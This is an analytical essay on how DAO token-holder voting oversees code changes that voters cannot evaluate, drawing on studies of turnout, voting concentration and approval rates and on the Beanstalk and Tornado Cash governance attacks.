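# Token-holder voting as oversight of technical changes it cannot evaluate

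## How token holders approve a change to code

In token-holder voting, the people who own a blockchain project's tokens vote, usually with one vote per token, on how the project spends its money and which code it runs. Most of them are not programmers. The code they approve often controls other people's savings, and in many projects it takes effect without any further human decision. Their votes are a public record of lay people overseeing technical work they cannot check, which makes them relevant to plans for lay groups to approve changes written by AI systems.

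A blockchain is a shared ledger that many computers keep in agreement, so that no single operator can alter it. *Smart contracts* (De Filippi, Wray and Sileno, 2021) defines a smart contract as code deployed in a blockchain environment. Such code can hold money and pay it out under fixed rules. For example, Compound, a lending project on the Ethereum blockchain, uses smart contracts to take deposits and make loans without bank staff. Mistakes in this kind of code can be permanent. *Smart contract security*, a guide on Ethereum's website, lists past losses that include a wallet fault that permanently locked up more than $300 million.

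Someone still has to be able to change the code, and Compound gives that power to the holders of its governance token, COMP. Compound's *Comp and Governor* defines COMP as the administrative rights of the system divided into 10 million tokens. Such a project is called a decentralized autonomous organization, or DAO. The glossary entry *Decentralized Autonomous Organization* defines a DAO as a system in which people govern themselves through self-executing rules on a public blockchain.

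Holders who do not want to follow every vote can assign their votes to a delegate. Compound's developers envisioned the delegate as a trusted party who follows proposals more closely. *How to set up on-chain governance*, a guide from OpenZeppelin, a security company whose contracts many DAOs use, describes a template in which tokens carry no votes until their owner names a delegate. Holders who want to vote directly must therefore name themselves. Most projects also set a quorum, the minimum amount of votes needed for a result to count.

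### From forum draft to running code

Suppose a developer wants Compound to use a new version of the contract that calculates interest. The developer posts a draft on the project's forum, where anyone can dispute its aim or, if they have the skill, read the code. This discussion has no fixed length and is not binding. The developer or the project may then pay outside security specialists to review the code, which is called an audit, but the voting contract accepts proposals without one.

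The formal process begins when someone with enough delegated votes submits the proposal to the voting contract. Compound's documentation puts the bar at 25,000 COMP. From that moment a clock runs, and with the settings of 2021 it ran as follows:

- Days 1 and 2 are for review. Nobody can vote yet, but holders can read the proposal, move tokens or change delegates. When the two days end, the contract records how many votes each address has, and tokens bought later carry no weight in this vote.
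- Days 3 to 5 are for voting. The proposal passes if a majority supports it and at least 400,000 votes, 4% of all COMP, are in favor.
- Days 6 and 7 are the timelock, a compulsory delay between approval and execution.
- After the timelock, any Ethereum user can trigger execution, and the new code takes over.

The whole path takes at least a week, including a two-day review period that token holders added by vote. Until April 2021, voting opened one block, or about 13 seconds, after a proposal was submitted. Token holders then approved *Governance Analysis Period* (2021), archived on Tally, a website for following and casting such votes. Its proposer wanted to give the community and developers more time to audit new contracts and look for errors. The review period helps a holder who cannot read code only if someone else uses it to check the change.

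Other projects use different delays, voting periods and quorums. OpenZeppelin's guide uses a one-day delay and a week of voting, and puts the usual quorum at 4% of all tokens. Cosmos' *Governance Parameters* lists a 14-day voting period and a 40% quorum for the Cosmos Hub, a separate blockchain. Compound's own figures are historical, as a later proposal on Tally would replace the voting contract with one that lets holders adjust the delay, voting period and quorum.

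The timelock gives people a last chance to inspect the code and lets users who dislike the decision withdraw their money before the change takes effect. Voters cannot vote on the proposal again. If someone finds a fault on day 6, a corrective proposal would itself take a week and arrive too late. The proposer can still cancel, and so can anyone else if the proposer's votes have fallen below the submission threshold. Otherwise, the approved code can be executed on schedule.

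Many projects therefore appoint a guardian, a person or small group with emergency power to pause the system or cancel a proposal. The guardian of Compound's first voting system could cancel any proposal before execution, as OpenZeppelin (2020) noted in its audit. Compound's later Pause Guardian can only switch off new deposits, borrowing, transfers and the seizure of collateral. It cannot switch them back on or stop users from repaying loans or withdrawing. A related body is the security council, a group of key holders who must jointly sign upgrades or emergency actions.

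Outsiders cannot always tell who holds such powers. Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2024) examined 16,427 DAOs in *Demystifying the DAO Governance Process* and found 555 in which something other than the voting contract controlled privileged functions. Most DAOs did not document whether they had a guardian, so members had little way to tell whether one was a safeguard or a back door.

### What voters read and what the machine runs

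A proposal has two parts. The description is ordinary text that explains the change and argues for it. The payload is the set of instructions that the blockchain runs if the proposal passes. The proposer writes both, and they travel as separate fields of the same submission. Two invented proposals show the difference:

| Description | Payload |
|---|---|
| "Pay the documentation team a grant of 20,000 tokens." | Call contract 0x51c0…9e2d, function `transfer(address,uint256)`, with 0x8f3a…b702 and 20000000000000000000000 |
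| "Fix a rounding error in the interest calculation." | Call contract 0x2d94…07af, function `_setImplementation(address)`, with 0xe61b…4c38 |

A patient reader can work out most of what the grant does. Token contracts usually count in very small units, so the long number is 20,000 followed by eighteen zeros. The reader has to find out elsewhere whether 0x8f3a…b702 is really the documentation team's address.

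The upgrade is harder to understand because its payload contains nothing about interest or rounding. The instruction replaces the existing code with the code at 0xe61b…4c38. To learn what that code is, a voter has to look up the address, get the source code and compare it with the old version. The table shows these instructions in readable form, but the blockchain stores them in an encoded form that voting websites translate.

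Nothing in the usual process forces a proposal's description to match its payload. Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mind the Gap* that the machine enforces only the payload, while voters mainly read the description. Compound's first voting contract would even accept an empty description, which OpenZeppelin listed as a minor fault in its audit.

### Four things a voter might judge

A voter might ask whether the goal is good, whether the payload matches the description, whether the code is correct, and whether the author is trustworthy. Answering these questions requires skills that have little in common.

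To judge the goal of a change, token holders need to know the project and have some sense of who gains and who loses. An hour reading the forum thread is often enough, and they don't need to know how to program. It is fair for token holders to decide this question because they own what is at stake, although their interests can differ from those of other users. A change in lending limits also requires financial judgment that many holders lack.

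To check that a payload matches its description, a reviewer works out what the payload will do and compares that with what a reasonable reader would expect from the description. For a change of settings, this can take minutes. The April 2021 proposal at Compound contained two instructions, one for the review period and one for the voting period, and its text explained both. For an upgrade, the check takes a programmer hours or days, and even then the payload alone may not be enough to tell whether it matches the description. Cai and colleagues give the example of a transfer whose amount depends on a market price at the moment of execution. The price comes from an oracle, a component that feeds outside data to code on a blockchain.

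Many proposal descriptions do not give voters enough information to compare them with the code. Ma and colleagues ran an automated check on 25,051 proposals and found that only about a tenth fully accounted for their code. The most common problem was that the text did not describe the code at all, and 14,601 of the 16,497 proposals with this problem came from a single platform, Aragon. On Tally, which serves Compound and other large projects, about a quarter of proposals passed. Most of the failures were omissions, which are not evidence of deceit but leave voters just as uninformed.

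A payload can do what its author meant and still fail in a case the author did not foresee. Finding such cases commonly takes specialists days or weeks. One of the two high-severity faults that OpenZeppelin found in Compound's first voting system is an example. The timelock contract gave each approved action an identifier computed from its contents and scheduled time, so if a proposal contained the same action twice, both copies received the same identifier. Running the first copy cleared the entry, which made the second copy fail. The whole proposal then failed, because all the actions in a proposal succeed or fail together. Each step looks harmless in isolation, and no description would have revealed the problem.

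Audits catch many such faults but miss others. The Enterprise Ethereum Alliance's *EthTrust spec*, a standard for certifying contracts, warns that no amount of review can guarantee that a contract is free of vulnerabilities. Compound's Proposal 62, an upgrade that holders approved in 2021, had an honest goal and a known author but contained a costly bug.

Trustworthiness is the easiest of these judgments to make, since a voter needs only a few minutes and some knowledge of the author's past work. People who cannot read code often rely on it in place of judging match and correctness, but a good reputation is decent evidence against theft and much weaker evidence against honest mistakes. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, also argued in *Notes on Blockchain Governance* (2017) that if voters lack technical knowledge and simply defer to one dominant group of experts, it is not clear that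 voting decentralizes anything.

Saying that token holders cannot evaluate a change, then, means that they lack the skill or time to determine match or correctness for themselves. They may still judge the goal well. It is uncertain how many holders are in this position. Cai and colleagues take it as a working assumption, which they did not measure, that most members lack the expertise and only a small fraction decode payloads.

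### Why a small holder has little reason to read the code

Even token holders who have the skill to evaluate a code change rarely gain enough from reading it to justify the time. The economist Anthony Downs made this argument about national elections in *Economic Theory of Political Action* (1957). Becoming informed takes time, and a voter benefits from voting correctly only if their own vote decides the result. In a large electorate, the chance of that is so small that the expected benefit doesn't justify even a little time spent on research. Remaining uninformed is then sensible, and economists call it rational ignorance.

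The same calculation applies to token votes. If a holder would lose D when a bad change passes, and has a chance p of deciding the outcome, reading the code is worth at most p × D, and only if it would reliably reveal the fault. For someone who has $1,000 in tokens, would lose half of it, and has a one in 10,000 chance of deciding the outcome, getting the vote right is worth five cents. For a fund that has $10 million in tokens, would also lose half, and has a one in ten chance, it is worth $500,000, which would pay for an audit. Weighting votes by wealth therefore gives the largest holders the most reason to read the code, unlike in Downs's one-person-one-vote elections.

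Downs also distinguished information that takes effort to acquire from information that people pick up without trying, from newspapers or conversation. In a token vote, the description takes almost no effort to absorb but the payload does, so it would be unsurprising if votes followed the description. Paying people to vote may not help. In a 2021 essay, Buterin wrote that rewards for voting still leave little incentive to research the question, since a careless vote earns the same reward as a careful one.

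Ignorance can still harm the group. Every holder would gain from a well-informed electorate, but each would receive that gain without doing any of the reading, so each has reason to leave the work to others. A single competent reader who finds a fault and publishes it may be enough to warn everybody. Downs recognized that some people would inform themselves because they enjoy it, expect a very close result, want to sway other voters or lobby over policy. Their equivalents in a DAO are hobbyists, large holders and delegates. The voting rules do not guarantee that any of them will look at a particular proposal before it passes, and measured turnout suggests that most holders do not vote.

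### Votes that run code and votes that tell people what to install

Compound's vote is what Buterin calls tightly coupled, meaning the result changes the software automatically. In a loosely coupled vote, the result is only a signal, and people must still choose to download and run the new version. Ethereum has held loosely coupled votes on changes to its own rules.

Buterin argued that tightly and loosely coupled votes would have the same effect if organizing took no effort, because a dissatisfied minority could always run different software. In practice, the default matters a great deal. After a tightly coupled vote, the change takes effect by default, so the minority has to organize a fork, a rival version of the blockchain without the change. After a loosely coupled vote, people who conclude that bribes or deception produced the result can decline to install the change.

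Even a fork offers little protection for lending projects. Buterin's 2021 essay gives the example of MakerDAO, another project that holds users' deposits. If an attacker gained control of its votes, the community could start a new MakerDAO, but the deposits would remain in the old one.

Between these extremes, token holders vote to instruct particular people. On some blockchains, by passing an upgrade vote, they tell the validators, who run the blockchain's software, which version to install. Validators often vote as well, with tokens that others have staked with them. Elsewhere the result goes to a security council for signature, or to a foundation. In the off-chain votes that Ma and colleagues describe, the developers carry out the decision by hand and keep full control of the contracts, so the researchers excluded such projects from their study. A human step like this lets someone with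 technical skill refuse a bad change, but also a good one. It protects nobody if the installers trust the vote as much as the voters trusted the change's author.

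## Who votes and how much a vote filters

In most large DAOs, the owners of a small minority of tokens decide each vote, and most proposals that reach a vote pass. Neither fact shows whether voting stops bad changes, because a few well-informed voters might catch them, and authors might bring only sound proposals to a vote.

### How many tokens take part

*On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) examines the governance contracts of 48 Ethereum DAOs with large treasuries and records who held their tokens on September 1, 2025. In 36 of the 48, holders must register before they can vote, and in 15 DAOs registering means locking up tokens for a time. On average, holders had registered only 21% of the eligible tokens. Turnout cannot exceed the registered share and may be lower, since registered holders can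 still skip a vote. Indifference explains only part of the low registration. In 14 of these DAOs, exchanges and trading or lending contracts held more tokens than holders had registered, and many such contracts give the tokens' owners no way to register.

*Slaying the Dragon* (Balietti, Saggese and colleagues, 2025) puts average participation in DAOs at about 6.3%, compared with 70–80% in corporations. Participation is also low when measured by members instead of tokens. *Evaluating DAO Sustainability and Longevity Through On-Chain Governance Metrics* (2025) reports that in the median DAO, 4.16% of members had cast a vote or submitted a proposal on the blockchain, and that smaller DAOs tended to have higher participation.

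The best source for figures on individual projects is older. *Blockchain Governance* (Falk, Pathan and colleagues, 2024) covers the voting history of four large projects up to December 2022. The four are Compound and Aave, which are lending projects, Uniswap, which runs an exchange, and Lido, which stakes Ethereum's currency on its users' behalf.

| Project | Share of all tokens cast in the average vote | Average number of voters | Votes held |
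|---|---|---|---|
| Compound | 7.7% | 72 | 141 |
| Lido | 5.6% | 6.5 | 149 |
| Uniswap | 4.6% | 773 | 29 |
| Aave | 3.2% | 122 | 130 |

Six or seven voters at Lido cast a larger share of the tokens than 773 voters did at Uniswap, so the number of voters is a poor measure of how much of the voting power took part.

Some people cast votes that do not count. Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues found in *The Hidden Shortcomings of (D)AOs* (2023) that almost 30% of the votes on an average day at ENS, a naming service for Ethereum addresses, came from accounts with no voting power. They suspect that many of these users did not know they had to delegate their tokens to themselves first.

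Turnout is not always low. *Democracy for DAOs* (2025) reports that about 64% of voting power is cast on average in a family of DAOs on the Internet Computer, a separate blockchain. Approval there is also high, and a few accounts with large holdings may dominate the results.

Workload may be one reason that participation stays low elsewhere. Tchuente (2026), in *Monitoring Limits in DAO Governance*, followed 136 DAOs from 2020 to 2022 and compared each with itself over time. Up to about nine proposals a quarter, a 10% increase in proposals was associated with roughly 11% more active voters, but above that level it was associated with only about 6% more. Busy quarters may also differ in other ways, such as having a dispute, so the pattern does not prove that workload was the cause. Vitalik Buterin raised a similar concern in January 2026, when he named decision fatigue among the problems that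 new DAO designs should address (The Block, *Vitalik Buterin calls for 'different and better' DAOs beyond token-holder voting*, 2026).

### How few voters can decide

In 39 of the 48 DAOs that Pahari and colleagues examined, the ten largest token holders had more than half of the voting power. At Curve, a trading project, an intermediary called Convex controlled 53% of the votes, enough to win any simple majority alone. Curve gives the most votes to people who lock up their tokens for four years. Many holders avoid the lockup by handing their tokens to intermediaries like Convex, which lock the tokens and keep the votes.

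Earlier studies counted the smallest group of delegates who together held a majority. Fritsch, Müller and Wattenhofer (2022), in *Analyzing Voting Power in Decentralized Governance*, reconstructed the holders, delegates and votes of three projects from blockchain records. On March 1, 2022, it took 8 delegates to form a majority at Compound, 11 at Uniswap and 18 at ENS. Feichtinger and colleagues extended the count to 21 DAOs, using data up to January 31, 2023. They left out tokens in exchange accounts and smart contracts. Fewer than ten participants held a majority in 17 of the 21 DAOs, and three or fewer did in about half.

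Those figures describe the votes that people could cast. Many delegates don't vote, so even fewer people can decide an actual vote. Falk and colleagues found that in most votes, it took the three or four largest voters to reach half of the votes cast. Votes were similarly concentrated in Tchuente's data, where the three largest voters cast 89% of the votes in the median quarter.

All these studies count blockchain addresses or try to group them, so the number of people is uncertain. One person can control several addresses, which makes power look more dispersed than it is. In the European Central Bank working paper *Who to regulate?*, Born, Gati and colleagues tried to identify the top voters at Aave, MakerDAO, Ampleforth and Uniswap in 2022 and 2023. Most were delegates, and about a third remained unidentified. The rest were mainly individuals and blockchain companies, along with student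 blockchain societies and venture capital firms.

Whether voters can read code affects how well they can oversee it. Nobody has measured this ability directly, but Kitzler, Balietti and colleagues came close in *The Governance of Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2023). They searched 872 DAOs for voters whose addresses marked them as project owners, administrators or developers. In the median DAO, these insiders cast about 4% of the votes. They held a majority on average in 66 DAOs and decided at least one proposal by themselves in 178. Insiders are more likely than other voters to understand a change, but they are also more likely to have written it, in which case their votes add no independent check.

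Large voters seldom force a result on small ones. Fritsch and colleagues compared the biggest delegates, who together held at least 90% of the votes, with everyone else. The two groups took different sides on only 6 of 84 Compound proposals and on one Uniswap proposal. The two groups may have held the same views, or the small voters may have followed the large ones.

### How often proposals pass

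*Voting Biases in Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Governance* (Balietti, Saggese and Strohmaier, 2026) analyzed 127,281 proposals and about 51 million votes on Snapshot from October 2020 to November 2023. Snapshot is a website where DAOs vote without paying blockchain fees, and trusted members usually carry out the result. Options to approve a proposal received about 80% of the voting power on average. The sample includes opinion polls and budget decisions as well as changes to code.

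Older studies of votes on the blockchain itself found similar or stronger support. Among the studies Balietti and colleagues review, Faqir-Rhazoui and colleagues (2021) reported that between 75% and 90% of proposals passed on three early platforms. Messias and colleagues (2024) found that Compound proposals received an average of 88.6% of votes in favor, with a median of 97.7%.

The strongest predictor of an option's support was whether the proposal's author had voted for it. Options the author voted for received 58.8 percentage points more of the voting power than otherwise similar options. Part of this gap comes from the authors' own votes. Among proposals where other people also voted, the gap was 45.6 points, and it fell to 29.7 when the researchers removed the author's votes. In the largest financial projects, where voters have more at stake, the full gap was about half that of the whole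 sample.

Snapshot normally shows each vote as soon as it is cast, and proposal authors tend to vote early. In 54% of proposals with at least ten voters, the author voted first. Less-informed voters may therefore be taking the author's vote as a cue. The data also fit another explanation, that authors consult the community beforehand and then back the option people already prefer.

*Democracy for DAOs* reports that Internet Computer voters reject "motion" proposals, which tend to consist of discussion and suggestions, more often than other proposals. This may be because voters object more readily to what they can understand, judging goals and leaving the code to others. But the difference in rejection rates is weak evidence for this, since people may draft suggestions less carefully than upgrades.

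### When a majority knows more than its members

The best argument for letting many poorly informed people decide is the Condorcet jury theorem. Suppose a question has one right answer, each voter has the same probability p of choosing it, and voters' errors are independent. If p is above one half, a majority is right more often than a single voter, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows.

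Suppose each voter independently has probability p of being right. With three voters, the majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are, which has probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), or about 57% when p = 55%. With 101 voters, the chance of 51 or more correct votes is about 84%, so a majority can be fairly reliable even when each voter is barely better than a coin toss.

By the same arithmetic, if each voter is right only 45% of the time, a majority of 101 voters will be right about 16% of the time, and a larger crowd would do worse. Voters could easily be right less than half the time on faulty proposals, because someone who reads only a persuasive description of a harmful change will usually approve it. Even many favorable forum comments will not help if the commenters have read the same description.

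Token voting also loses much of the benefit of having many voters. If three large voters of similar size can decide the outcome, the chance of a correct result is closer to 57% than to 84%, however many small holders take part. If one intermediary controls a majority of the votes, the result is as reliable as that intermediary's judgment.

Correlated judgments similarly reduce the majority's accuracy, even when everyone has an equal vote. Suppose that 21 of the 101 voters copy one person, while the other 80 judge independently and everybody is right 55% of the time. When the person they copy is right, the majority almost always is too. When that person is wrong, at least 51 of the 80 independent voters must be right, which happens only about 7% of the time. Overall accuracy is about 58%, down from 84% when all the voters judge independently. If 51 voters copy the same person, the majority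 is right 55% of the time, the same as a single voter.

DAO voters can make the same mistake for many reasons, such as reading the same description of a proposed change, seeing how its author voted or relying on the same audit. *Voting-Bloc Entropy* (2025) therefore proposes measuring decentralization by blocs of voters who act alike, which a count of token owners can miss.

A small electorate can still decide well. If three independent voters are each right 90% of the time, their majority is right 97% of the time, which beats a majority of 101 voters who are each right 55% of the time. Low turnout could help if uninformed voters abstain and leave the decision to people who have studied it. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1996), whose work Balietti and colleagues cite, showed that abstaining can be rational for that reason. The turnout and concentration studies establish that few people decide,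 but they don't measure how often those people are right about code, which is the main question.

### What a weak filter leaves behind

A filter is useful to the extent that it treats bad proposals differently from good ones. The following numbers are invented to illustrate the point. Suppose that 5% of proposals are faulty, and that voters approve 97% of the faulty ones and 99% of the sound ones. Out of 10,000 proposals:

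| | Sound | Faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Put to a vote | 9,500 | 500 |
| Approved | 9,405 | 485 |
| Rejected | 95 | 15 |

Voters approve 9,890 proposals, of which 485, or 4.9%, are faulty, compared with 5% before the vote. They reject 15 faulty proposals and 95 sound ones.

These voters still made the right decision on 9,420 proposals, or 94%, but approving every proposal would have been right 95% of the time. When faults are rare, voters can be right about most proposals and still miss nearly every fault. The vote can therefore be expected to catch faulty proposals only if the 55% in Condorcet's calculation holds for those proposals in particular.

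In general, the odds that an approved proposal is faulty equal the odds before the vote times the ratio of the pass rate for faulty proposals to the pass rate for sound ones. Here that ratio is 0.97 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.98, so the vote barely changes the odds. If voters rejected half of the faulty proposals and still approved 99% of the sound ones, the faulty share of approved proposals would fall to 2.6%.

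A high approval rate does not show how well a vote filters out faulty proposals. If 5% of proposals are faulty and voters approve 95% of all proposals, they may have rejected exactly the faulty ones. They may also have rejected 5% at random, in which case an approved proposal is as likely to be faulty as any proposal was before the vote.

Most of the filtering may also happen before the vote. Suppose, in the example above, that authors had begun with 1,400 faulty drafts and withdrawn 900 after criticism on the forum. The whole process would then have stopped 915 of the 1,400, or 65%, even though the vote stopped only 15. Studies of formal votes cannot detect this because their data don't include withdrawn drafts. Balietti and colleagues accept that such screening may explain part of the high approval they found.

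Early screening of drafts is a fair objection to inferring from approval rates that oversight has failed. The vote may deserve some of the credit for that screening, if authors withdraw weak drafts because they fear losing in public. But in this account the forum's technical readers find the faults, and a project could employ such readers without holding a vote. Early screening also depends on the author's cooperation. Several projects hold an informal poll before the binding vote, but Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026) point out in *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* that a proposer can skip the poll.

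### Whether the vote protects holders' interests

Defenders of token voting can also reply that checking code is the auditors' job, while the vote is meant to stop a small team from changing the rules for its own benefit and to give changes a legitimacy that the team could not supply. Born and colleagues report that proponents make this argument in economic terms, presenting decentralized governance as an answer to the principal-agent problem, in which managers pursue their own ends rather than the owners'.

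The subjects of the proposals give this defense some support. *Fairness in Token Delegation* (2025) sorted 3,981 proposals from DAO forums by subject and counted 798 about treasuries and budgets but only 234 protocol upgrades. Holders can object to an overpriced grant without reading code. They also sometimes overrule powerful members. When Uniswap voted on expanding to another blockchain, the venture capital firm a16z opposed the plan, and Falk and colleagues recount that the community outvoted it with help from some of a16z's own delegates.

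Vitalik Buterin's August 2021 essay *Moving beyond coin voting governance* challenges this defense. It calls decentralized governance necessary in some contexts but dangerous, and argues that projects must move beyond voting by token. According to a summary published at the time by ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, the two main problems he saw were that holders have unequal power and poor incentives, and that attackers can buy votes.

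The same arithmetic that discourages small holders from reading code also makes vote buying a problem. *Votes as buy orders*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, explains that voters who sell their votes keep the whole bribe but bear only a small part of the resulting harm. In an invented case, 1,000 people hold equal shares of a project, and a proposal would steal $10 million from them. Each stands to lose $10,000. If a single vote changes the chance of the theft by one percentage point, selling it costs the voter $100 on average, so a $200 bribe is attractive. An attacker could buy 501 votes for about $100,000.

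Attackers can also buy or borrow tokens. Falk and colleagues estimated that changing the outcome of most votes in their sample would have cost hundreds of millions of dollars in tokens, assuming other voters did not react. Compound's experience in July 2024 suggests this estimate overstates the protection that cost provides. Pahari and colleagues describe how a group gathered more than 680,000 COMP, about 7% of the supply, and borrowed part of it from Compound itself. Its first two proposals failed. On the third, the group cast most of its votes in the last 34 minutes, and the proposal passed by fewer than 50,000 votes despite strong opposition on the forum. Opponents had probably stayed away because they expected it to fail again.

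That vote was about money and control, which lay holders should be able to judge, but the check on interests still failed. Among 28 recorded incidents, the same researchers counted ten in which attackers acquired tokens to win a vote. Five succeeded, and in each of the five that failed, a trusted party had the power to block the result. Kitzler and colleagues found that in 1,202 of 8,116 proposals, or 15%, enough tokens changed hands in the days before the vote to shift a majority. Ordinary trading could account for some of these shifts.

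Design choices can reduce the danger. In Pahari and colleagues' study of centralization, no DAO that made voters lock up their tokens had suffered an attack of this kind, presumably because an attacker could not sell before the price fell. *Decentralized Autonomous Organization Governance* reaches a compatible result with a mathematical model of one large holder and many small ones. In the model, concentrated ownership slows a project's growth, but less so when tokens are hard to trade and participants have long-term incentives. However, locking also drove holders toward intermediaries like Convex.

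The defense of token voting is therefore plausible for ordinary budget disputes but weaker against a determined buyer. It also leaves out the most important part of technical oversight, which is checking the code. If token holders judge only whose interests a change serves, someone else has to check the code, and their approval is no evidence that anyone has.

### What data would separate these views

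To measure how well votes filter out faulty proposals, researchers would need to know which proposals were faulty, including those that were rejected or withdrawn. Independent reviewers could examine a random sample of passed, rejected and withdrawn proposals without being told the outcomes. Researchers could then compare the pass rates of faulty and sound proposals that reached a vote. Forum records could show who found the fault in each withdrawn draft, and whether the author withdrew it because of a paid audit, a volunteer's comment or the prospect of defeat.

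Snapshot allows a DAO to encrypt votes until the poll closes, which offers a way to test the explanations for the author's influence. Hiding votes should shrink the author's advantage if voters are following the author's visible vote, but change it little if authors simply back good or popular options. A fair test would have to assign hidden voting at random, because the DAOs that choose it may differ from the rest.

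The claim about interests can be tested by comparing proposals that benefit everyone with proposals that benefit their authors or the largest holders at others' expense. If voting works as a check, voters should reject the self-serving proposals more often, even when the descriptions are well written and the backers hold many tokens.

Faults are hard to study mainly because they are rare. If voters had rejected only 3 of 100 faulty proposals, researchers could be fairly confident that votes stop fewer than one in ten such proposals. But if 5% of proposals are faulty, finding 100 faulty ones means reviewing about 2,000, and Compound's token holders had voted on only 141 by the end of 2022. Researchers would have to pool records from many projects and pay for a lot of expert review.

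## Proposals whose description hid what the code did

An attacker can steal from a DAO by submitting a proposal whose harmless description hides malicious code, and letting the token holders approve it. Neither of the best-known examples fits this pattern exactly. Beanstalk lost about $182 million in April 2022, but its attacker did not need anyone else's vote. In Tornado Cash, holders lost control of the voting system in May 2023, but the attacker put the harmful code in place only after they had voted.

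### A theft next to a donation

Beanstalk was an Ethereum project that issued the Bean, a currency its developers meant to keep at one dollar. People who deposited Beans or certain other assets with the project received votes immediately. Anyone with 0.1% of the votes could submit a proposal.

On April 16, 2022, an unknown person who had deposited about 212,000 Beans submitted proposals 18 and 19. Proposal 18 would hand Beanstalk's assets to the attacker, and proposal 19 would send $250,000 worth of Beans to Ukraine's official cryptocurrency donation address. According to rekt.news' *Beanstalk*, the attacker named the donation "Bip18", so anyone looking for proposal 18 by name would have found the wrong one.

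Proposal 18 did not carry a false description in the usual sense, because Beanstalk's function for submitting proposals accepts instructions and a contract address but no text, according to gmhacker.eth's reconstruction of the attack in *Hack Analysis*. The attacker had published readable source code for the donation, but nobody could have read the code behind proposal 18 beforehand. According to Team Loan Rangers' course presentation *The Beanstalk $BEAN exploit* (2023), the attacker created that contract only in the transaction that carried out the vote.

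The developers saw both proposals. At a public meeting on the day of the theft, Beanstalk's three founders said these were the first proposals to appear without the regular contributors' knowledge. They found this odd, but assumed the same donation had been submitted twice and thought no more about it.

### Borrowed votes and unread code

Beanstalk's rules allowed a two-thirds majority to carry out a proposal one day after its submission, while voting was still open. Just over 24 hours after submitting the proposals, the attacker used a flash loan, which a borrower takes out and repays within a single blockchain transaction. The whole transaction fails if the borrower does not repay, so lenders ask for no collateral. In that one transaction, the attacker:

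1. borrowed about $1 billion in dollar-pegged currencies, along with about 32 million Beans and some other assets;
2. converted most of this into assets that Beanstalk accepted and deposited them, which gave the attacker almost 79% of all votes, according to BeInCrypto;
3. voted for proposal 18 and triggered its emergency execution, which sent the project's assets to the attacker;
4. repaid the loans, sent $250,000 to Ukraine and kept about $76 million.

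The figure of $182 million is higher because it also counts the project's own Beans, which lost nearly all their value.

With the borrowed votes, the attacker had more than two thirds of the total, enough to pass the proposal even if every other holder had studied it and voted against it. Without the loan, the attacker had only a small deposit and would have needed to win over other holders. gmhacker.eth points out that Beanstalk's ordinary procedure was safe from this attack because it carried out proposals only after voting had closed, and nobody can hold a flash loan open that long. The founders agreed that the missing protection against flash loans was the main fault and said it was not technically hard to fix.

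Because the proposals were misread, Beanstalk also lost a day in which it could have defended itself. The founders still had owner's powers over the code. After the theft they used those powers to pause the project and remove its voting system, and they could have done the same on April 16. Reading the code would not have alerted them, since proposal 18 pointed to an address with no code, but a request from an unknown author to run the contents of an empty address was reason enough for suspicion. Beanstalk is therefore good evidence that technically skilled people can overlook a dangerous proposal, but poor evidence that a misleading description can win over voters, because the attacker did not have to persuade any.

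Beanstalk had also paid a firm, Omniscia, for an audit. Blockworks' *Algo Stablecoin Protocol Beanstalk Cut Down by Governance Hijack* reports that Omniscia said the exploited code differed from the version it had audited. The founders replied that the emergency function had been there since the project's launch. Whoever was right, an audit of the project's own code could not have covered a proposal that appeared one day before the theft.

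### Code replaced after approval

Tornado Cash mixes its users' cryptocurrency so that outsiders cannot trace where it came from. People who lock up its TORN tokens vote on upgrades. In May 2023 an attacker submitted a proposal, claiming it used the same logic as an upgrade holders had already approved. The stated purpose was to penalize participants who cheated, according to the newsletter writer Molly White. Holders approved the attacker's proposal on May 20, according to The Block's *Attacker uses malicious proposal to take over Tornado Cash governance* (2023).

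Unlike the old contract, the new one contained a function that could destroy the contract. After the vote, the attacker used this function and then placed different code at the same address. The replacement gave the attacker 1.2 million votes, more than the roughly 700,000 that genuine holders had, according to The Defiant's *Hackers Steal $1M From Tornado Cash, Then Propose to Fix Governance Takeover*.

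People who review code on a blockchain normally assume that the code at an address cannot change. Ma and colleagues explain how an attacker can replace it after a proposal is approved. Ethereum can calculate a new contract's address from its creator's address and the number of contracts that creator has already made, or from the creator's address, a number the creator chooses and the new contract's starting code. The attacker uses the second method to create an intermediate contract, which uses the first method to create the proposal's contract. Later the attacker destroys both and recreates the intermediate contract at its old address. Its count of contracts has returned to zero, so the next contract it creates gets the same address as the approved one and can contain any code.

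A careful reader who compared the two versions before the vote could have found the extra function, but would have found no instruction to create votes or take money. To object, the reader would have had to understand why an upgrade that can destroy itself is dangerous. This is harder than checking whether a payload matches its description, because on the day of the vote most of the payload did match.

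Unlike Beanstalk's attacker, the Tornado Cash attacker depended on other people's votes. *SoK*, a survey of attacks on DAOs (Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues, 2024), found that the attacker had bought some TORN, but that the community approved the proposal because it so closely resembled an earlier one. At most, about 700,000 genuine votes could have been cast on the proposal.

Accounts differ on how long the proposal was public. White says it was submitted on May 20, while The Block says it was approved that day. The attacker's next proposal appeared on May 21 and passed on May 26. If the malicious proposal followed the same timetable, it was open to inspection for about five days before it passed.

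Unchained credits the first public warning to samczsun, a researcher at the investment firm Paradigm, who posted it on Twitter on May 20, after the attacker had already created the false votes. The attacker took 483,000 TORN that holders had locked up to vote. Behnke (2023), in *Explained*, valued these at about $2.17 million, but most sold for about $890,000, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash DAO passes attacker's proposal to hand back control* (2023).

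The attacker then proposed returning control of the voting system to the holders, and the proposal passed by 517,000 votes to zero. The holders were fortunate, since the attacker had 1.2 million votes and could have kept control or changed the mixing service. To regain control, they had to approve more code from the person who had just deceived them.

### How often descriptions and code disagree

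Ma and colleagues published the earlier of two large measurements, the automated check in which only about a tenth of proposals fully accounted for their code. Their paper gives several other percentages that look inconsistent until one sees which proposals each of them covers:

| What the automated check found | Proposals | Share of 25,051 |
|---|---|---|
| Text did not describe the code | 16,497 | 66% |
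| Text described an action, but there was no code for it | 2,651 | 11% |
| Text described only part of the code | 3,830 | 15% |
| Text fully accounted for the code | 2,536 | 10% |

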